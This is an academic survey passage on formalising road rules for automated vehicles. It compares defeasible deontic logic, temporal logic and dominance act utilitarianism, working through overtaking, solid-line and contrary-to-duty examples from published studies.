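| Ahead of the ego | Oncoming lane | Exception that applies | Verdict |
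|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist at 8 mph | Clear | e₂ | May cross |
| Cyclist at 8 mph | Truck approaching | None | Must not cross |
| Cyclist at 12 mph | Clear | None | Must not cross |
| Car at 8 mph | Clear | None | Must not cross |
| Car at 25 mph | Clear | None | Must not cross |
| Parked van | Clear | e₁ | May cross |

A car or tractor at 8 mph is as slow as the cyclist and takes about as much clear road to pass, but neither is on the list.

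Adding the electric scooters takes one new rule and one new priority, and the existing lines don't change. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) points out that exceptions can have their own exceptions. If a police officer ordered drivers to wait behind the cyclist, an engineer could add a rule p that forbids crossing in that case, and the priority p > e₂.

The derivation depends on the words "necessary" and "clear", which the logic does not define. An ego vehicle that turns off in 200 m could follow the cyclist until then, so passing is arguably unnecessary. "Stationary vehicle" is also less precise than it looks. The summary in *Road markings* refers to a stationary vehicle "blocking the lane", a condition not in Rule 129.

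### Queensland's overtaking rules

Legal scholars call such expressions open-textured. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, tried to deal with both exceptions and open texture. Queensland's Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of any approaching traffic and can safely overtake the vehicle. The team encoded it as a prohibition without premises, a permission with two, and a priority:

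- r140: ⇒ [F]overtake
- r140exc: clear-view ∧ can-safely-overtake ⇒ [P]overtake
- r140exc > r140

If the car's data do not establish a clear view, the exception does not apply and the prohibition stands, so a gap in the data makes the car more cautious. Under other rules, a gap can make it less cautious. The team encoded Rule 142 as a general permission to overtake on the right, which other rules can override, for example when the vehicle ahead is turning right and signalling. If a camera misses the indicator, that override does not apply and the permission stands. The effect of missing information therefore depends partly on whether the drafter made permission or prohibition the default.

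To decide when "can safely overtake" is true, the team then built two ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of the things in a driving scene and the relations between them. One covers the car's behaviour, such as its speed, direction and lane, and the other covers its surroundings, such as road markings, weather and other vehicles. Together they have 63 classes and 96 properties. A driving simulator filled them with new data every 0.05 s.

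The researchers then wrote 694 database queries to determine which propositions were true at each time step. Some are simple look-ups, such as whether the vehicle is a bicycle. Safe overtaking requires calculation, and the team reduced it to whether the car keeps a safe distance and whether it can change lanes safely. They tested these conditions with published methods, including a safe-distance checker from the Munich group whose motorway rules the previous section described. Once the queries have run, a program called Turnip applies the rules to the resulting facts.

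Defeasible deontic logic handles the exceptions in Bhuiyan and colleagues' method, but not the vagueness, although they credit it with both. A query turns "safely" into true or false before the logic is applied, and an engineer could attach the same queries to a temporal formula.

In one simulated pass lasting 11.1 s, the system checked 222 time steps. Of the steps shown, only the 118th was unlawful, because the car did not allow for an approaching vehicle. The system classed the whole manoeuvre as illegal because a single unlawful step is enough.

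The team also compared the system's verdicts with people's. They designed eight overtaking scenarios, each with two manoeuvres that were clearly legal or clearly illegal and three that were close to a threshold. If the calculated safe distance were 10 m, for example, gaps of 1 m and 20 m would be clear cases, and gaps of 9 m and 11 m would be borderline. Eight driver trainers and 24 other licensed drivers watched videos of the manoeuvres and made 400 judgements in all.

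| Manoeuvres | Judgements | Disagreed with the system | Average agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 160 | 27 | 85% |
| Borderline | 240 | 95 | 59% |

Participants who called a manoeuvre illegal also had to explain why. Agreement on the reasons was similar, at 86% for clear cases and 59% for borderline ones.

Bhuiyan and colleagues take the low agreement on borderline cases as a sign that those cases really are borderline, but a system threshold that differs from the participants' could also produce it. Suppose every participant believed that a safe gap was 15 m and the system used 10 m. The participants would all reject gaps of 9 m and 11 m, while the system would reject only the 9 m gap. Agreement would be 50%, although the participants were unanimous. The clear cases would not reveal the mismatch, since 1 m is too short and 20 m is long enough by either threshold. So the experiment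 supports the thresholds only roughly. To locate them more exactly, the team would have to vary the gap in small steps and find where people change their verdict.

The participants' judgements are also an uncertain standard. Some participants, including driver trainers, marked a manoeuvre as illegal because the car overtook on the left, although this was lawful. Bhuiyan and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to such mistakes and to the difficulty of judging from video. They may well be right, but if the participants don't reliably know the law, their agreement is also weaker evidence. A panel of traffic lawyers would have tested legality better.

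*Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (2024), a longer article on the Queensland rules, presents a framework for determining which rules and open-textured expressions need further interpretation. The framework may be the most useful result for legislators because it shows which words an engineer will otherwise have to define.

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a British system that uses formalised rules to advise a car which actions would comply, whereas the Queensland system judges a recorded manoeuvre. The British project deliberately keeps the rules separate from the car's own software.

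### Adding time and the person responsible

The rules in the Queensland system contain no dates or durations. The system accounts for time through the data, applying the rules again every 0.05 s. Chan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, build time into the logic and use the Highway Code as their example.

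Earlier versions of this temporal logic attached bounded intervals, which have a start and an end, to events. Chan and colleagues also allow right-open intervals, which have a start but no fixed end, so that a car can reason about an event before it can determine when the event will finish. This suits the solid white line, because the ego may not be able to determine where the line ends when it reaches the start, but it must detect at once that the prohibition has begun.

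Their other change is the directed obligation, which names the person responsible for an event, who may not be the person who carries it out. This matters for Queensland's Rule 145, which forbids a driver to speed up while another driver is overtaking them across the dividing line of a two-way road. Bhuiyan and colleagues encode this as a prohibition on "anotherDriver_IncreaseTheSpeed". The other driver appears only in the proposition's name, which is an arbitrary label to the program. A directed obligation includes the responsible person in the formula, so a program can reason about who is at fault.

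This matters particularly for automated cars, where software carries out the pass and the responsible person might be a passenger, an operator or the manufacturer. Chan and colleagues also want the car to detect misbehaviour by its passengers. People still have to decide who should be responsible before the logic can record it.

### What the method leaves to people

The main advantage of defeasible deontic logic over plain implications is that a lawyer can compare the rules with the statute almost line by line. Each exception has its own rule, and the derivation shows the reason for the verdict, such as that the ego crossed because e₂ applied and overrules w. If the verdict is wrong, the derivation also helps locate the error, which is either a wrong fact, a missing rule, or a reversed priority.

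People still have to write those priorities. This is easy for Rule 129, because its text makes clear which provision is the exception. Where two separate rules conflict and the law doesn't specify which takes precedence, an engineer has to decide, and the program will apply that priority even if it is wrong. If someone typed w > e₂ by mistake, the ego would wait behind every cyclist where the line is solid, and the derivation would still look orderly.

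As with plain implications, someone also has to anticipate the exceptions. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, note that automated cars sometimes have to breach existing rules to stay safe. A swerve across the line to avoid an accident counts as a violation unless the engineer has encoded that exception. Even if software translates the statute into rules, a person has to check that nothing is missing.

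People also have to choose the thresholds. Legislators set the 10 mph limit, and the engineer has to decide how much empty road counts as "clear". The verdict changes abruptly at each threshold. The ego may cross when the cyclist is going 10 mph but must not at 10.1 mph, even though the danger is practically the same and few sensors could reliably tell the two speeds apart.

A threshold treats all cases on the same side of it alike, even when their risks differ. If "clear" means at least 122 m of empty road, an ego that can see 123 m gets the same permission to pass the cyclist at 8 mph as one that can see a kilometre. An engineer can add rules for intermediate distances, but each adds another sharp threshold. The superiority relation doesn't help, because it ranks one rule above another without measuring how much stronger it is. It also doesn't weigh the danger of passing against the time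 lost by waiting. Capturing such differences requires numbers or a ranking of outcomes, for instance by which rules they violate and how badly.

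## Why is "always" not the same as "ought"?

The motorway formulas express a duty by stating what always happens, while the defeasible rules for the solid white line have separate operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas think the difference matters. They argue that temporal logic alone is unsuitable for reasoning about a car's duties, and they begin with four statements about a lane change. In the journal version of their paper, *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021), these are:

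- The car *will* eventually change lanes. This concerns what happens, and it may come true only because the car hits a slippery patch.
- The car *can* change lanes. This concerns an ability, which the car may never use.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes. This concerns agency, because the car ensures the lane change by what it chooses to do.
- The car *ought* to change lanes. This concerns an obligation, which the car may fail to meet.

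Four situations are enough to show that no two of these statements are equivalent:

| Situation | Will | Can | Sees to it | Ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car slides into the next lane on ice, out of control | Yes | No | No | No |
| It stays behind a tractor although the next lane is free | No | Yes | No | No |
| It cuts recklessly into the next lane | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A police officer orders it to change lanes, but its steering has failed | No | No | No | Yes |

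The last row is open to dispute, since many philosophers hold that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allow that a car may fail in its duty because it cannot change lanes. But in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, Shea-Blymyer (2021) concedes that the logic they both favour cannot properly express an obligation that is impossible to fulfil.

Linear temporal logic describes a single course of events, so it captures only "will". Some other temporal logics can express that p happens in at least one possible future. Alternating-time temporal logic can express that an agent has a strategy that guarantees p whatever the others do, which comes close to "can". But Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that it has no built-in notion of obligation, so their case against temporal logic rests mainly on the fourth statement.

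### Necessity implies truth

In the logic of necessity, □p means that p is necessarily true. In temporal logic, which is one version of it, □p means that p is true now and at every later moment. In both, □p → p holds for every p. The duty to stay in lane therefore cannot be written as □stay, because that would imply that an ego vehicle that ought to stay in its lane does stay there. Shea-Blymyer makes the same point about a stop sign. If "the car ought to stop" meant that the car stops in every possible world, it could never drive through the sign, even if its brakes failed.

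Things get worse once the ego has broken the rule:

1. □stay (the duty)
2. ¬stay (the ego has pulled out)
3. stay (from 1, because □p → p)
4. stay ∨ □brake (from 3, because "p or q" is true whenever p is)
5. □brake (from 2 and 4)

So the ego ought to brake. But the same steps with "accelerate" in place of "brake" prove that it ought to accelerate, since anything follows from a contradiction. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want to know what a car ought to do after it has violated a duty, and under this reading of □ every answer is provable.

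For some rules, an engineer may want □p → p to hold. A survey by Alechina, Dastani and Logan in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) distinguishes enforcing a norm by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, from enforcing it by sanctioning, which allows violations and responds afterwards. Removing "overtake" from a planner's list of manoeuvres is regimentation, and within a model of that planner the ego always stays in its lane. On a real road it can still skid across the line, and it then needs a rule for what to do there.

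### Standard deontic logic and a puzzle about passing

Georg von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951, and the system that grew out of his work is called standard deontic logic. It replaces □ with an operator O. Op, "it ought to be that p", is true when p holds in every ideal world, meaning every world in which all obligations are met. The actual world need not be ideal, so Op does not imply p. A weaker principle, axiom D, takes the place of □p → p:

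Op → ¬O¬p.

If p is obligatory, its opposite is not. This rules out conflicting obligations but allows violated ones.

Standard deontic logic also has difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply because another obligation has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the example of having to pay a fine if you do not return your library books on time. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man who stays at home although he ought to go and help his neighbours. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, but ought not to tell them if he stays at home.

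A similar puzzle arises in passing. Suppose the ego has slowed to 15 m/s and is following 20 m behind a car that also drives at 15 m/s. If the ego stays in its lane and accelerates at 1 m/s², it hits the other car after about 6 s. If it moves into the opposite lane without accelerating, it never gets past. Suppose also that once it has pulled out, another car closes the gap and it cannot drop back. Four statements then seem reasonable:

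1. O¬enter: the ego ought not to enter the opposite lane.
2. O(¬enter → ¬accelerate): it ought to be that if the ego does not enter, it does not accelerate.
3. enter → O accelerate: if it enters, it ought to accelerate.
4. enter: it enters.

In standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

5. O¬enter → O¬accelerate (from 2, because obligation carries over an obligatory "if-then")
6. O¬accelerate (from 1 and 5)
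7. O accelerate (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬accelerate (from 7 and axiom D)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, so once again any statement follows from them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fault must lie with the formalisation, standard deontic logic or our intuitions.

O is outside the brackets in statement 2 but inside the conditional in statement 3. Giving both conditionals the same form removes the contradiction, but neither way of doing so produces good advice.

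If statement 2 becomes ¬enter → O¬accelerate, it no longer applies, because the ego vehicle has entered. That leaves O¬enter and O accelerate. Standard deontic logic combines these into O(¬enter ∧ accelerate), a duty to stay in lane and accelerate, which means driving into the slower car.

If statement 3 becomes O(enter → accelerate), it adds nothing to statement 1. In an ideal world the ego never enters the opposite lane, so every conditional about entering is true there, including "if it enters, it does not accelerate". Line 6 still follows, and an ego that is already in the opposite lane has a duty not to accelerate.

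### Readings that avoid the contradiction

A better repair is to treat "ought to accelerate, given that it enters" as a single two-place operator, O(accelerate / enter). It is true if the ego accelerates in the best of the futures in which it enters. Suppose staying behind at a steady speed is best, entering and accelerating is second best, and entering without accelerating is worst. Then the ego ought not to enter, but given that it enters, it ought to accelerate. Shea-Blymyer uses a ranking of this kind for a rule that holiday cottages must have no fence, but that any fence must be white. This reading fits van der Torre and Tan's description of contrary-to-duty obligations as referring to "sub-ideal circumstances", whereas standard deontic logic considers only ideal worlds.

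The drawback is that O(accelerate / enter) and the fact that the ego has entered no longer imply an unconditional duty to accelerate. If they did, line 7 and the contradiction would return. A planner therefore has to derive what it ought to do given its actual situation, rather than just collect the unconditional duties.

Another solution is to assign the duties to different times. Before the ego pulls out, it ought not to enter the opposite lane and ought not to accelerate. Once it has pulled out, it can no longer avoid entering, and it ought to accelerate. These duties do not conflict because they hold at different moments. This works for accelerating but not for duties that apply during the violation. Suppose the ego ought not to be in the opposite lane, ought to have its left indicator off in its own lane, and ought to have it on in the opposite lane. An ego in the opposite lane is breaking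 the first duty while the last one applies, so the puzzle returns. Shea-Blymyer reports that a logic with time operators solved a puzzle about helping a friend and apologising but worked poorly for the fence puzzle, where the violation also continues.

A defeasible rule that overrides the others once the ego has entered seems an easy solution, but it must preserve the difference between overriding a prohibition and violating it. An ego that crosses a solid line to pass a cyclist travelling at 8 mph does nothing wrong, because an exception defeats the prohibition. If the ego crosses illegally and then accelerates to get clear, it has still done something wrong, even though accelerating is now its best option. Shea-Blymyer cites an objection that these cases become indistinguishable under a mechanism that releases an agent from a duty. The objection applies if the contrary-to-duty rule cancels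 the original prohibition. A rule that overrides only the duty not to accelerate can leave the prohibition in place, and with it the record of the violation.

Piazza and Sabatini still list contrary-to-duty obligations among the well-documented limitations of standard deontic logics. They describe an alternative called input/output logic, which is about 25 years old. It treats a norm as a rule of inference that takes a situation as input and returns what is obligatory in it, rather than as a statement that is true or false in ideal worlds.

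### The temporal logician's reply

An engineer who writes □stay as a test for a car doesn't have to accept the argument from necessity. The five-line derivation assumes both that □stay is true and that the ego has pulled out, whereas a test checks whether a drive satisfies □stay. If the ego pulls out, □stay is false of that drive and its negation, ◇¬stay, is true. There is no contradiction, and nothing follows about braking or accelerating.

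Rizaldi and Althoff use traffic rules in this way. To establish who is liable after a collision, they check a trace from the car's black box against each rule with a separate procedure, which returns "true" exactly when the trace satisfies that rule. If the trace violates one rule, the results for the others do not change.

The engineer can also add a formula for the case where the first is violated, □(enter → accelerate). An ego that never enters satisfies both formulas. One that enters and accelerates breaks only the first, and one that enters without accelerating breaks both. The two formulas therefore separate the three futures ranked under the conditional obligation, although someone still has to decide that breaking one formula is better than breaking two.

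Without the second formula, the engineer faces a practical version of the problem that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe. In the runtime monitoring that *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* covers, a drive violates a norm once no continuation could satisfy it. As soon as the ego crosses the line, every continuation violates □stay, whether it returns at once or stays out until it hits a truck. A planner that accepts only plans satisfying □stay would find none, and the formula would not rank returning above staying out. So the argument from necessity does identify a gap in a specification with only "always" formulas about ideal behaviour.

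*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* describes conditional obligations with four parts: a condition, a required result, a deadline and a sanction. For a pass, the condition might be that the ego vehicle is in the opposite lane, the required result that it is back in its own lane, the deadline the end of a 12 s timer, and the sanction a call to the safety supervisor. Once triggered, the obligation stays in force until the ego vehicle meets or violates it. A temporal logic formula with operators for the past can identify the moment of violation, and a monitor can evaluate it using only the drive so far.

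An older method, originating with the logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger, adds a proposition meaning "there is a violation". "The ego ought to stay in its lane" then becomes □(¬stay → violation). If the ego pulls out, "violation" becomes true and the formula remains true. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas know of this method but want a logic that models obligation directly, without a new basic proposition for every new concept or situation. Their objection that a designer has to build in each explicit rule applies here too. Both objections concern how much a designer has to add and how uniform the method is, and neither shows that the added formulas give wrong verdicts.

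### A dispute about a privacy act

A different challenge to temporal logic comes from Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, whose author also worked on the Queensland overtaking rules. Governatori accepts that an engineer tests formulas against a course of events and argues that the test can still give the wrong legal answer. The example is an invented privacy act with three sections:

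- Nobody may collect personal information (A) without a court order (C).
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (B) excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information (D) unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all of them agreed.

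To formalise the act, Governatori used "always not" for prohibition and "eventually" for permission. The reason is that deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, and "eventually p" is the same as "not always not p". The first attempt at the excuse began with the condition □¬A ∧ A, "A is forbidden and A happens". This can never be true, for the reason that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give. Governatori therefore introduced an operator ⊗, where p ⊗ q means that p always holds or that q makes up for a failure of p, at the same moment or later. The act became:

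- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → ◇A
- N3: □¬A → □¬D
- N4: ◇A → ◇D

The company's conduct is illegal but satisfies all four formulas. The destruction satisfies N1, and N2 doesn't apply because there is no court order. N3 was meant to forbid collecting medical information when collecting personal information is forbidden. But its condition is that nobody actually collects personal information. The company does, so N3 is true whether or not it also collects medical information. N4 is true because the company collects both.

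The same thing could happen with traffic rules. For example, the rules might excuse a driver who illegally crosses a solid line if the driver returns promptly, but allow the driver to pass a second vehicle before returning only if the crossing was permitted. An ego vehicle that crosses illegally, passes two cars and returns promptly would satisfy formulas with the same structure as N1 to N4, even though it was not allowed to pass the second car.

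Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies with these formulas and not with temporal logic. "Permitted" and "will eventually happen" have completely different meanings, so a translation that equates them was bound to fail. They sorted all possible courses of events with three ordinary temporal formulas, here slightly simplified:

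- **Fully compliant:** □(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- **Weakly compliant:** ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □((¬C ∧ A) → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D)
- **Violating:** ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B)))

Every course of events falls into exactly one class. The company's conduct is a violation because at some moment it collects medical information without a court order. Alechina and colleagues add that a realistic rule would set a deadline for destroying the information, just as the duty to return to the lane needed a deadline.

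Governatori had anticipated part of this reply. The paper concedes that it shows only one formalisation to be unsuitable, and that the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic. Governatori traces the paradox to the idea that something is permitted if it happens in at least one legal state. A compensated violation leaves the company in a state that is still in some sense legal, so the violation counts as permitted. Governatori also considers working out which courses of events are legal and then writing formulas to match, but calls this useless because people would already have done the legal reasoning.

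Alechina and colleagues are right about what temporal logic can express. Their formulas give the correct verdict on every case in the example and can be applied to conduct that nobody has judged in advance, so "useless" is too harsh. But Governatori is right that people did some of the reasoning. The act makes permission to collect medical information depend on permission to collect personal information. Alechina and colleagues worked out that both depend on a court order, C, and wrote C into each formula. If a later amendment also allowed collection of personal information with the person's consent, they would have to change all three formulas. They could reduce the work by defining a proposition "permitted" once and reusing it, but a person would still have to maintain the definition. In a logic with a suitable permission operator, the rule about medical information could stay as it is,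 and permission to collect medical information with consent would follow from the amendment.

### What an obligation operator adds

Deontic and temporal logic therefore differ in what they can state and infer. A deontic logic can express a statement about permissions, such as "If the ego may cross the line, it may also pass the second car", and combine it with other norms to derive new ones. A temporal formula only describes conduct and has no operator for "ought", but a car can still follow it, as one does in Liu and colleagues' simulator.

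An obligation operator doesn't guarantee better reasoning either. In the earlier conflict, the 12 s deadline requires the ego vehicle to return to its lane, but the safe-gap rule forbids it. In standard deontic logic, these two duties together contradict axiom D, so any statement follows. A temporal logic check is more informative. If the ego vehicle doesn't return, the check shows that it broke the deadline and kept the gap rule, but not which rule it should have broken.

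The two approaches can also be combined. The logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use adds operators for agency and obligation to a full temporal logic, which describes what happens. Logicians are still working on such combinations, as in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) ("STIT" stands for "seeing to it that").

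## How can a duty not to pass be derived from preferences?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derive obligations using Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU), a logic that the philosopher John Horty set out in a 2001 book. The designer lists the ways events could unfold and gives each a number for how good it is. Any duty not to pass then follows from these numbers and the definition of "ought", so the designer does not write "do not pass" as a rule. "Act utilitarianism" means judging each act by its results, and "dominance" is the method of comparing those results.

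### Moments, histories and actions

DAU represents possible futures as a tree. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is a complete path that starts at the root and never ends. H_m is the set of histories that pass through moment m. Histories that have separated never rejoin, so each moment has only one past.

An action is a set of histories. Whatever the ego does at m makes some futures impossible, and the action consists of the futures that remain possible. If the ego stays behind the slower car, it rules out every future in which it is in the opposite lane a second later. Whether the slower car speeds up, turns off or carries on remains open. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list three constraints on actions:

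- Every history through m belongs to exactly one of the ego's actions at m.
- One agent's action never takes away another agent's options at the same moment. If the ego pulls out, the oncoming driver can still either brake or keep going.
- Two histories that separate only after m belong to the same action at m. The ego cannot choose now between futures that have not yet divided.

A statement such as "the ego will return to its lane" may be true on some histories through a moment m and false on others. DAU therefore evaluates each formula at a moment on a particular history, written m/h. The set |A| consists of the histories through m on which A is true.

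The ego sees to it that A when its action guarantees A:

m/h ⊨ [ego cstit: A] if and only if Choice(h) ⊆ |A|.

Here Choice(h) is the action that contains h. The ego sees to it that A on history h if A is true on every history in that action. Other drivers and chance may still determine which of these histories comes about. The "c" stands for Brian Chellas, who introduced a similar operator.

By this definition, an ego that is sliding on ice and cannot avoid the next lane "sees to it" that it changes lanes, because every action open to it has that result. This contradicts the previous section's table. To match the table, DAU has a stricter operator, dstit ("deliberative" seeing to it), which also requires A to be false on at least one history through m.

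### Values, dominance and "ought"

The value function assigns a number to every history. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume, for simplicity, that all agents share one value function, as if everyone on the road had a common goal.

A game described by Shea-Blymyer illustrates why the assumption matters. Two players each hold two shoes that do not match, and each decides independently how many to give away. A matching pair is worth more than two odd shoes. If each player's duty follows from that player's own payoffs, both ought to keep their shoes, and each ends up with 2 points. If they had swapped one shoe each, both would have had 3. Likewise, cars with separate value functions could all do their duty and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

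DAU compares actions by dominance, an idea that *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) traces to game theory. The paper also connects what an agent ought to do with what the agent believes, whereas the basic definitions below do not consider what the ego knows.

For two sets of histories, X ≤ Y means that every history in Y is at least as good as every history in X. To compare two actions K and K′, DAU considers each combination of choices by the other agents separately:

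K ≤ K′ if and only if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every S.

S is one such combination, and K ∩ S contains the histories in which the ego does K while the others do S. K′ strictly dominates K if K ≤ K′ but not K′ ≤ K.

Suppose, for example, that the ego is choosing how closely to follow the slower car, and the histories have these values:

| | Car ahead drives steadily | Car ahead brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
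| Ego keeps a 20 m gap | 8 | 5 |
| Ego keeps a 5 m gap | 7 | 0 |

The 20 m gap dominates because its result is better in both columns. If the results weren't separated into columns, neither gap would dominate, because the worst result with the 20 m gap (5) is below the best result with the short one (7).

An action is optimal if no other action strictly dominates it. When the ego has finitely many actions, at least one is always optimal. The definition of "ought" is then:

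⊙[ego cstit: A] holds at m if and only if K ⊆ |A| for every optimal action K at m.

The ego ought to see to it that A if and only if every optimal action guarantees A. Permission is the absence of a duty to the contrary, so it corresponds to weak permission in defeasible logic.

A rule that required whatever happens in the best history would give anyone who could win a bet a duty to gamble, since the best history is the one in which they gamble and win. Bartha's 2002 review of Horty's book, *Agency and Deontic Logic*, explains how dominance avoids this. Nobody can guarantee a win, so gambling is not better than refraining in every circumstance. Similarly, the best history for the ego might be a quick pass on a road that happens to be empty, but that alone does not give it a duty to pass.

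### The ego behind the slower car

In the 2020 example, the ego vehicle can either stay behind the slower car or change lanes at the first moment, m. If it changes lanes, it reaches a second moment, m′, where it can either change lanes again to return to its original lane or remain in the opposite lane. The values below are illustrative.

| History | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Ego stays behind, and the slower car soon turns off | 10 |
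| h₂ | Ego stays behind for a long time | 9 |
| h₃ | Ego pulls out and changes back at m′ | 6 |
| h₄ | Ego pulls out and changes back one step after m′ | 5 |
| h₅ | Ego pulls out and changes back two steps after m′ | 4 |
| h₆ | Ego pulls out, remains out and collides | 0 |

At m, the action "stay" is the set {h₁, h₂} and the action "pull out" is {h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆}. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rank every history of staying above every history of passing, because staying eliminates the risk of a collision. In the table, the worst history of staying is worth 9 and the best history of passing 6. Staying therefore dominates whatever the other drivers do, and it is the only optimal action. The ego does not change lanes at m on either h₁ or h₂, so

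⊙[ego cstit: ¬change] holds at m.

This is the duty not to pass. (The 2020 paper puts "for all histories" in front of ¬change. Taken strictly, that would make the formula false at m, since the ego does change lanes on some histories through m.)

Only the order of the values matters. The duty would be the same if staying were worth 100 or 99 and passing 4, 3, 2 or 1. But the duty depends on a clear separation between the two groups. If h₃ were worth 9.5, the values of staying would run from 9 to 10 and those of passing from 0 to 9.5. Neither action would then dominate, and the duty would disappear, unless the other drivers' choices separated the ranges. This matters for passes that are worth some risk.

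### What the ego ought to do once it has passed

If the ego pulls out anyway, it violates its duty and arrives at m′. The histories h₁ and h₂ are no longer possible, and only h₃ to h₆ remain. "Change back" is now the set {h₃, h₄, h₅}, with values from 4 to 6, and "remain out" is {h₆}, with value 0. Changing back dominates, and on all three of its histories the ego changes lanes within two steps:

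⊙[ego cstit: ◇[0:2] change] holds at m′.

The ego now has a duty to return, although nobody wrote a rule for an ego that has violated the duty not to pass. The same definition and six values give both duties, which do not conflict because one holds at m and the other at m′.

To get sensible duties after a violation, though, the designer did have to rank the passing histories against one another. If the designer had cared only about preventing passes and had given h₃ to h₆ the value 0, the duty not to pass at m would be unchanged. But at m′, changing back would no longer be better than remaining out, so both actions would be optimal and the duty to return would disappear.

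The two-step limit comes instead from the tree, which contains no history in which the ego chooses to change back and needs three steps. If the designer added such a history and valued it at 3, the derived duty would be to return within three steps. The limit is therefore only as reliable as the designer's model of how long a return can take.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that duties in DAU do not always carry over from one moment to the next. Even if the ego ought at m to ensure that something is true at the next moment, m′, it may have no duty at m′ to ensure that it is true. In the passing example, the ego ought at m to ensure that it is in its own lane at m′. If it pulls out, no action at m′ can put it in its own lane at that moment, so the duty lapses. Duties do carry over if the ego acts optimally at m, but only trivially, because by staying behind the ego has already ensured that it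 will be in its own lane.

An unfulfilled duty to do something eventually need not persist either, even if the ego can still fulfil it. Suppose the ego at m′ fails to change back and the gap in front of the slower car narrows. The ego can still force its way in, but it can also stop on the far verge, which the designer has valued more highly. The ego then no longer has a duty to return and ought to stop on the verge instead. Duties in DAU depend only on the remaining futures and their values, not on what the ego ought to have done earlier.

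### The rule "oncoming traffic implies change lanes"

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare their derivation with two simpler methods, one of which uses a single temporal formula at both moments, for example "there is a future in which the ego changes lanes one or two steps from now". They object that this is too permissive at m, where the ego should preferably not change lanes at all, and too restrictive at m′, where the ego may also return immediately. Both objections are correct, but an engineer would be unlikely to choose a formula that does not specify which lane the ego is in.

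The other method is a reactive implication, and their example is "oncoming-traffic ⟹ change lanes". They object that a human designer has to build in such a rule. A more immediate problem is that the rule, read literally, is dangerous. If the ego is behind the slower car in its own lane and a truck approaches in the opposite lane, the condition is true and the rule sends the ego into the truck's path. It would do this every time the ego met another vehicle on a two-lane road. The rule makes sense only for an ego that is already in the opposite lane, so it needs a guard:

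□((opposite-lane ∧ oncoming) → change).

Adding the rule "do not enter the opposite lane" gives a second formula:

□(own-lane → ¬change).

At m, the ego is in its own lane, so only the formula about its own lane applies, and it requires the ego to stay. At m′, the ego is in the opposite lane with a vehicle approaching, so only the guarded rule applies, and it requires the ego to change back to its own lane. DAU selects these two actions. To allow the same two steps for the return, an engineer can replace "change" in the guarded rule with ◇[0:2] change.

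In this example, two short rules give the same instructions as the tree of histories, and a planner can reapply them at each moment without further theory. The 2020 paper makes explicit rules look worse than they are because it compares the derivation with a rule that is missing a guard. But the derivation still has some advantages.

**Deriving duties from preferences fills gaps in the rules.** If the ego is in the opposite lane and no vehicle is approaching, neither formula applies, so the ego may stay there until an oncoming vehicle appears. If the designer's tree includes this situation and every history of returning has a higher value than every history of remaining out, DAU yields a duty to return in this case too. An engineer could get the same result by deleting "oncoming" from the guarded rule, but would first have to notice the gap.

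**DAU takes ability into account.** Suppose the ego is level with the slower car and has no room to move over. The guarded rule still requires it to change lanes. In DAU, the ego has a duty to return immediately only if at least one of its actions guarantees an immediate return, and here none does. If dropping back or completing the pass is best, that is its duty instead.

**DAU never imposes contradictory duties.** An optimal action always exists, and no action can guarantee both A and ¬A, so the ego cannot have a duty to do each. Written rules can conflict, as the 12 s deadline for returning and the safe-gap rule do. In DAU, whether the ego should squeeze in or stay out depends on the values. If neither option dominates, the ego has a duty to do one or the other, but not either in particular. Shea-Blymyer considers this a weakness as well, because DAU cannot properly express a true moral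 dilemma, in which both duties remain in force.

The designer has to supply the tree and the values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022) that choosing a utility function implicitly embeds ethical and social values, which raises the question of who should choose it.

### Valuing histories without listing them

No designer can list every history of a real drive. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore describe the car as an automaton, with finitely many states and transitions between them. Each transition has a weight, and a fixed function combines the weights along a history into its value. This function can be a discounted sum, in which later weights count for less, so the value stays finite. If the weights were all positive and simply added up, every endless history would have infinite value, and all futures would be equally good.

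Another of their examples uses the time to collision as the weight and takes the minimum along each history. The best history is then the one whose shortest time to collision is longest.

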